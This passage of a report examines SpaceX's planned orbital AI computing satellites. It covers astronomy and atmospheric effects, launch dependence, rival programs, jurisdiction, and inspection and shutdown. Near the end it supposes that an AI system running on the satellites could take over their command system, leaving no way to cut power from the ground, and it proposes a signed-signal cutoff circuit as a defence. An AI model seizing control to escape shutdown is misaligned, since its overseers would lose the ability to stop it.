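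Observations of real satellites support this. *The Impact of Artificial Space Objects on Optical Astronomy* (2026) uses 32 million brightness measurements that the MMT9 observatory made in 2025. It concludes that a million satellites could compromise nearly all images a few degrees wide for several hours each night, even with exposures of a few seconds. Debris had only a minor effect.

The American Astronomical Society told the FCC that SpaceX's plan would waste public money already spent on federal observatories, and that SpaceX's reply did not resolve this concern. SpaceX has offered to share precise satellite positions and to work with the National Science Foundation, NASA and the Rubin Observatory to avoid interference. Accurate positions let astronomers schedule observations around some satellites, but that becomes much harder when more than half the sky is affected.

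Heat from the satellites is a newer problem for astronomers. AI1's radiators, at 70 °C, would emit most strongly at about 8.4 micrometers, within the range that infrared telescopes observe. SpaceX acknowledges that these telescopes can detect the heat and that no accepted limits on it exist. Because the radiators have to release heat in some direction, SpaceX can't hide them from the whole sky, even if it paints the satellite black.

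### Metals and soot in the upper atmosphere

When a satellite burns up, much of its aluminum becomes fine particles of aluminum oxide, which can stay in the upper atmosphere for years. In 2023, Daniel Murphy and colleagues at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that about a tenth of the larger sulfuric acid particles they sampled by aircraft in the stratosphere contained aluminum and other metals from spacecraft. Scientists worry that such particles could speed up reactions that destroy ozone and change how the atmosphere absorbs heat.

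José Ferreira and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a 250 kg satellite leaves about 30 kg of aluminum oxide when it burns up. A million AI1s that last five years would send 428,000 tons of satellites into the atmosphere each year, at least ten times the mass that arrives naturally from space. At the same ratio, they would leave about 50,000 tons of aluminum oxide annually. In a 2025 NOAA simulation, 10,000 tons a year warmed parts of the middle and upper atmosphere by up to about 1.5 °C. The simulation does not show the effect of 50,000 tons, and AI1 may leave a different share of its mass as oxide. But the quantity is large enough that SpaceX should measure the effect before it builds the whole constellation.

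Rocket launches add soot to the atmosphere. Christopher Maloney and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the world's rockets emitted about 1,000 tons of soot a year, and found that ten times as much could warm the stratosphere by 0.5 to 2 °C. Most of that soot came from kerosene. Starship's methane should burn more cleanly, though there are few in-flight measurements. The replacement flights, about 4,300 a year, would burn 4.7 million tons of methane. For every gram of soot the engines emit per kilogram of methane, these flights would add 4,700 tons of soot a year, part of it in the lower atmosphere, where rain soon removes it.

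SpaceX cites a 2022 report by the Government Accountability Office, which found that launches reduced ozone by much less than 0.1 percent, and European Space Agency studies that called the effect of reentries negligible. Those findings are reasonable for the number of launches and reentries at the time, but they are weak evidence about the effects of 200,000 two-ton satellites a year.

The company's best environmental argument is that computing in orbit would emit less carbon than gas-powered data centers on the ground. Running 120 GW of computing on gas for a year would emit roughly 420 million tons of carbon dioxide, while the methane for those 4,300 launches would emit about 13 million. This comparison leaves out manufacturing, and the advantage mostly disappears if the data centers on the ground use solar or nuclear power.

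SpaceX has also promised to start with a much smaller fleet, measure its effects and adjust before expanding. It says it will time some reentries to coincide with scientific measurements. The plan is sensible, provided SpaceX publishes the results and slows down if they are bad.

SpaceX has asked the FCC to let it leave some dead satellites in very high orbits or in orbit around the Sun, which would keep their metal out of the atmosphere. The FCC deferred the request. Each AI1 satellite would need about three-quarters of a ton of propellant to reach solar orbit using an electric thruster with an exhaust speed of 25 km per second, so its launch mass would rise by about a third.

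## How the physical base of frontier AI would change

Orbital computing would change where AI companies get electricity, cooling and sites, but they would still need the same chip suppliers. They would also need rockets, and SpaceX, which develops a competing model, would own most of the world's launch capacity for at least several years. For now, frontier developers train and serve their models on the ground, including on computers they rent from SpaceX.

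### What frontier AI rests on in late 2026

The three largest AI campuses, at roughly a gigawatt each, all run on chips that Nvidia or Amazon designed and TSMC made. The company that trains a model often doesn't own the building or the chips inside it.

SpaceX both develops AI and rents out computing capacity. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed a week before Musk's video, puts the combined capacity of the two Colossus sites at about 1 GW. In May and June 2026, the company agreed to rent a large share of its chips to two competitors. The GPU counts come from Fortune (2026), and the prices per GPU are calculated from them.

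| | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | $1.25 billion a month | $920 million a month |
| Term | May 2026 to May 2029 | October 2026 to June 2029 |
| Nvidia GPUs | about 325,000 | about 110,000 |
| Price per GPU | about $3,800 a month | about $8,400 a month |

Both contracts are for computing on the ground, according to Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure*. The prospectus passage that Willison (2026) quotes places Anthropic's capacity at Colossus and Colossus II. Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity* reports that Anthropic first took all of Colossus 1, which has over 220,000 GPUs and more than 300 MW. If the two GPU counts are right, the other 100,000 or so GPUs are at Colossus II.

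Only SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) mentions orbit. It says that Anthropic "expressed interest" in helping develop several gigawatts of computing capacity there, which does not commit Anthropic to anything. Matching the 435,000 GPUs in the two contracts would take about 6,000 AI1 satellites and at least 125 full Starship flights.

Google probably pays more than twice as much per GPU because it is getting newer chips, while Colossus 1 includes older H100s. Google described the rental as bridge capacity to meet demand for its Gemini Enterprise product, according to The Next Web. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) reports that Google could cancel the deal if SpaceX failed to deliver the chips by September 30.

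Anthropic already depends on a rival for some of its computing. SpaceX was training its own Grok 5 at Colossus II when it signed the contract with Anthropic, which either side can end with 90 days' notice. Anthropic also buys computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which limits the damage SpaceX could do, but Anthropic would have far fewer alternatives in orbit.

### What would leave the ground

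| Part of the system | If computing moves to orbit |
|---|---|
| Electricity | Solar arrays replace the grid connection, turbines and backup generators |
| Cooling | Radiators replace chillers and water |
| Site | A satellite and an orbital license replace land and a building |
| Processors and memory | The same factories on Earth make them |
| Communications | Lasers carry data to Starlink, which still needs ground stations and fiber |
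| Training data and stored files | Most stay on the ground |
| Staff | Repair technicians go, and factory and launch crews grow |

Chips make up most of the cost of AI computing, and SpaceX is in a weak position to secure them. SpaceX says in its prospectus that it has no long-term contracts with its direct chip suppliers and buys every GPU by individual purchase order. Tesla and Intel, its partners in the Terafab, are free to leave the project. A shortage at TSMC or the memory makers would therefore slow the deployment of both satellites and ground racks.

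Orbital computing would also require some new industry on the ground. Launch sites need methane plants, oxygen plants and a lot of power, and the satellite factory needs its own supply of silicon and aluminum. Towns near data centers might no longer have to host turbines and substations, but launches would bring more noise and traffic to the towns around them.

### Replacing the fleet every five years

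SpaceX warns investors that its satellites will wear out sooner than the computers they carry. If the satellites last five years, a developer keeping 10 GW in orbit would have to replace 2 GW a year, or about 13,300 AI1 satellites weighing 28,600 tons in total. Launching them would take 275 Starship flights a year at current capacity, or about 360 if they all went to the dawn-dusk orbit.

The developer could not safely pause these purchases. If launches stopped, a fleet of satellites evenly spread in age would lose a fifth of its capacity in the first year and all of it within five. After several Starship test flights, including the twelfth in May 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required an investigation before the rocket could fly again. A ground campus that couldn't get new chips would keep running its old ones, as Colossus 1 does with its H100s.

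SpaceX argues that this turnover is an advantage, because buildings designed for one generation of hardware are hard to refit for the next, while a satellite fleet can take each new generation as it arrives. If the fleet stayed the same size and each satellite lasted five years, the satellites would be two and a half years old on average, which is young for a large stock of computers.

Burning up working chips matters less when power is scarce. Newer chips do much more work per watt, so an owner on the ground would also have good reason to scrap five-year-old ones. But Anthropic is willing to rent H100s, which suggests that old chips still have considerable value in 2026.

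### Three ways it could turn out

The table sets out three outcomes based on the costs and network limits already described. The conditions and the judgments that follow are inferences, not company forecasts.

| Outcome | What it needs | Effect on ground campuses |
|---|---|---|
| Orbit is a niche for inference | Satellites that work reliably, and customers who will pay extra | They keep growing and do nearly all AI work |
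| Most inference is in orbit, with training on the ground | Starships that fly about 25 times each, satellites that cost about $500 per kg without the computer, and enough chips | They become mainly training centers |
| Training moves to orbit as well | All of that, plus much faster links or training methods that tolerate slow ones | Developers stop building larger ones |

Turyshev separates processing data from satellites and spacecraft from general computing for people on Earth. The first could move to orbit sooner because the data is already in space. A satellite that analyzes images in orbit can send down a short answer instead of the images, so its owner may accept a high price for computing. General computing has to compete with data centers on the ground. Turyshev finds that it needs a low mass per kilowatt, modest data traffic to the ground and enough years of useful work, all at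 once.

For the second outcome, suppose half of the AI computing that the IEA expects in 2030 moved to orbit. That is an average of 29 GW, or about 240,000 AI1s. Maintaining that number would take 48,000 new satellites and at least 1,000 Starship flights a year. SpaceX's prospectus describes a business of similar scale, launching about 10 GW a year, as commercially attractive. That would take 1,000 flights a year on the company's assumptions and nearly 1,400 at AI1's planned weight.

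A developer in that position would train a model in Texas or Indiana and send copies to the satellites. It could then add users without finding another gigawatt of power on the ground, and could also use the satellites to generate attempts for reinforcement learning. It would still have to expand its campuses as training runs grew.

The third outcome requires solving the bandwidth problem and making orbit clearly cheaper than the ground, because training methods that tolerate slow links work on the ground too. The prospectus mentions "coherent computing clusters across free space", but its example of work for the satellites is inference.

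Orbital computing looks most likely to remain a niche through 2030. Most inference could plausibly move to orbit in the mid-2030s if launch prices fall as Google expects. Training is the least likely to move. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has said that in about a decade people will see orbital data centers as a more normal way to build, according to ISS Tracker's *Planet bets on orbital data centers in partnership with Google*.

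The companies' public statements about orbital computing are inconclusive. SpaceXAI calls it "a near-term engineering program", but in an announcement meant to attract customers. The Star's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) reports that SpaceX's filing warns it "may not achieve commercial viability", but companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Spending is better evidence. SpaceX invested $7.7 billion in AI in the first quarter of 2026, but SpaceWar notes that the orbital program did not yet appear among its assets.

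### One company with the rockets, the satellites and a model

SpaceX tells investors that "control of the physical stack" will determine the future of AI. It already owns the rockets, the Starlink network and the developer of Grok. It would also own the computing satellites, and it hopes to make chips at the Terafab.

Musk controls SpaceX through Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board. He can vote 1.3 billion restricted Class B shares that he has not yet earned, which carried about a fifth of all votes before the offering. He earns 302 million of them only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and completes data centers beyond Earth that can deliver "100 terawatts of compute per year". That is a hundred times the annual rate he proposed in June, so the award gives him little reward for a successful fleet that falls short of that target.

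SpaceX has much more control over launch than over chips. By its figures, it carried 2,213 of the roughly 2,600 tons that reached orbit in 2025. Everyone else launched about 390 tons. That would be enough for some 180 AI1s, with a combined peak power of 27 MW. A competitor that wanted a gigawatt in orbit would have to buy launches from SpaceX or wait for another large reusable rocket.

SpaceX may not want to sell its launches. Basenor's *SpaceX S-1 Filing* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "we may prioritize our own launch payloads" over additional government contracts or outside customers to meet its goals for orbital computing. Basenor sells Tesla accessories and took the quotation from a reporter's social media post, so this is weak evidence of the exact wording, but the incentive is clear without it. A full Starship could carry about 48 AI1s, which would bring in $175 million to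 $290 million a year at the $30 to $50 per watt that Musk mentioned in August. Much of that would pay for chips, but an outside customer would still have to offer a high price to displace the AI1s.

SpaceX has served competitors before. It has launched satellites for Amazon's broadband network, which competes with Starlink, and its contracts with Anthropic and Google are together worth about $26 billion a year, more than SpaceX's total revenue in 2025. Refusing to launch for rivals could also lead to an antitrust case, and SpaceX acknowledges in its prospectus that its position in the launch market may attract regulators. Competitors therefore seem more likely to face high prices and long waits than outright refusal.

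#### Rival programs

| Program | Planned satellites | Progress | Rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, Starmind | up to 1,000,000 | First launch planned for late 2027 | Its own Starship |
| Starcloud | up to 88,000 | One satellite with an H100, November 2025 | SpaceX's Falcon 9 |
| Blue Origin, Project Sunrise | 51,600 | Applied to the FCC in March 2026 | Its own New Glenn |
| China, Three-Body Computing Constellation | about 2,800 | First 12 satellites, May 2025 | Chinese |
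| Google, Suncatcher | Two prototypes | First satellite, October 1, 2026 | A SpaceX rocket |

*As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Google's first prototype satellite, which is the size of a refrigerator and carries four TPUs, is working as expected. The chips run for only 15 minutes at a time before shutting down to cool, so Google will learn more from the year-long mission about radiation and launch damage than about continuous operation. Google can't test a link between satellites until it launches its second prototype.

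Blue Origin is the American rival least dependent on SpaceX. Its New Glenn rocket first reached orbit in January 2025 and should lift about 45 tons to low orbit. Launching 51,600 satellites as heavy as AI1 would take about 2,450 flights, or about 245 a year for a decade. Aetherflux, a space solar power startup, is aiming for its first computing satellites in 2027.

China has its own rockets and does not need SpaceX's permission to launch. Zhejiang Lab and the company ADA Space are building the Three-Body constellation mainly to process data in orbit. In January 2026 the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation announced a more ambitious plan to build gigawatt-class computing infrastructure in space within five years. American export controls would limit the chips the corporation could use, and Chinese rockets would have to carry far more than they do now. If the plan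 succeeded, though, orbital computing would have two large suppliers under two governments.

### Whose law applies

*Competitive satellite placement and the economic geography of the geostationary orbit* (2026) explains that the 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars countries from claiming an orbit as territory. Satellites are still subject to national law, however. Under Article VIII, the country that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it, and Article VI makes governments responsible for authorizing and supervising what their companies do in space. For Starmind, that government would be the United States, whichever country a satellite was passing over.

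The next table infers how existing rules would apply, since regulators have little experience with computing in orbit.

| Control | Ground campus | AI satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning, air and water permits | Cover the site | Cover only factories, launch pads and ground stations |
| Electricity regulation | Covers the grid connection | None |
| Launch and radio licenses | None for the computers | FAA and FCC |
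| Chip export controls | Cover shipments abroad | Cover shipments before launch and some transfers of control |
| Laws on AI developers | Apply | Apply |
| Physical inspection | Possible at any time | Possible only before launch |

Local and state governments would lose the most influence. A county can refuse a data center or make its owner install cleaner turbines, but it has no say over a satellite. Federal agencies would gain influence because every satellite needs a launch approval and a radio license. The FCC left environmental effects and astronomy out of its review, which suggests that these licenses would not automatically replace the local rules.

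Moving chips into orbit would not free AI developers from the laws aimed at them, because those laws depend on who makes or offers the model. SpaceX lists the European Union's AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California and New York among the rules that affect its AI business. Courts in those places would still have jurisdiction over a developer with staff and customers there.

Under American export rules, launching an item into space is not an export. Transferring control of a satellite to a foreign buyer can be one, and so is shipping chips to a foreign launch site. Renting a satellite to a foreign customer over the internet raises the same problem as renting them a server in Texas. Orbit has one clear advantage for enforcement, because nobody can take a GPU out of a satellite and smuggle it to another country.

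Companies could look for a lenient government, as shipowners do when they choose a flag. *Space AI* (2025) lists space laws in Britain, France and the United Arab Emirates, each with its own licensing rules. Avoiding American rules would be difficult for a company launching from American soil, because the FAA reviews the payload and the United States remains liable for damage it causes. An operator with access to a foreign rocket would have more freedom.

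Other governments would keep some power by controlling access to their markets. SpaceX needs each country's permission to offer Starlink there, and some countries require companies to keep data or equipment within their borders. *Competitive satellite placement and the economic geography of the geostationary orbit* describes proposals to make market access depend on how a satellite operator behaves, much as ports can turn away unsafe ships.

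Rules on personal data are hard to apply in orbit. *From Connectivity to Multi-Orbit Intelligence* (2026) points out that they are written for servers that stay in one place, whereas data can start in one country, pass through satellites registered in others and end up somewhere else. It proposes writing legal limits into the software that assigns work to satellites and keeping tamper-evident logs for auditors. That could work, but regulators would have to trust the operator's software or find a way to check it.

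### Inspecting the satellites, switching them off and attacking them

Inspectors can walk through a ground data center, count the racks and read the power meters, but they cannot do this with an AI1 satellite after launch. Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty lets countries visit each other's stations on the Moon, but it does not cover satellites in orbit. A government that wanted to know what chips a fleet contained would have to inspect the satellites at the factory or the launch pad, which would be fairly practical if one factory in Bastrop built them all.

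Outsiders could still estimate a fleet's total computing power, perhaps more easily than they could for data centers on the ground. Radar and telescopes can count satellites, and the area of a solar array limits how much power its chips can use. Outsiders could not see which model was running. They might notice preparations for large-scale training, because satellites flying a few hundred meters apart would be easy to distinguish from AI1s flying several kilometers apart.

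A satellite would be harder than a data center on the ground for anyone but its operator to switch off. Authorities can enter a data center campus or have its power cut, but a satellite makes its own electricity. They would have to order SpaceX to send a shutdown command, or take over its control centers. Either should work while SpaceX controls the fleet. If hackers, or an AI system running on the satellites, took over the command system, nobody could cut the power from the ground. SpaceX could reduce this risk with a separate circuit that cuts power to the chips unless it regularly receives a signed signal from the ground, but it would have to install the circuit before launch.

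Orbital computing would be harder to destroy with missiles than a data center campus, because a gigawatt that occupies one site on the ground would be spread over thousands of satellites. But debris from a missile strike could do more damage than the strike itself. Russia created more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris when it destroyed one of its own satellites in a 2021 test.

A cyberattack is the more serious threat, because all the satellites would probably run the same software. In 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of Viasat's satellite modems without affecting the satellite. SpaceX warns that a cyberattack or other hostile act could disable many of its satellites and set off a chain of collisions that made their orbits unusable. The company does not usually insure its satellites, so it would bear the loss. It also could not launch replacements into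 those orbits until they were safe.
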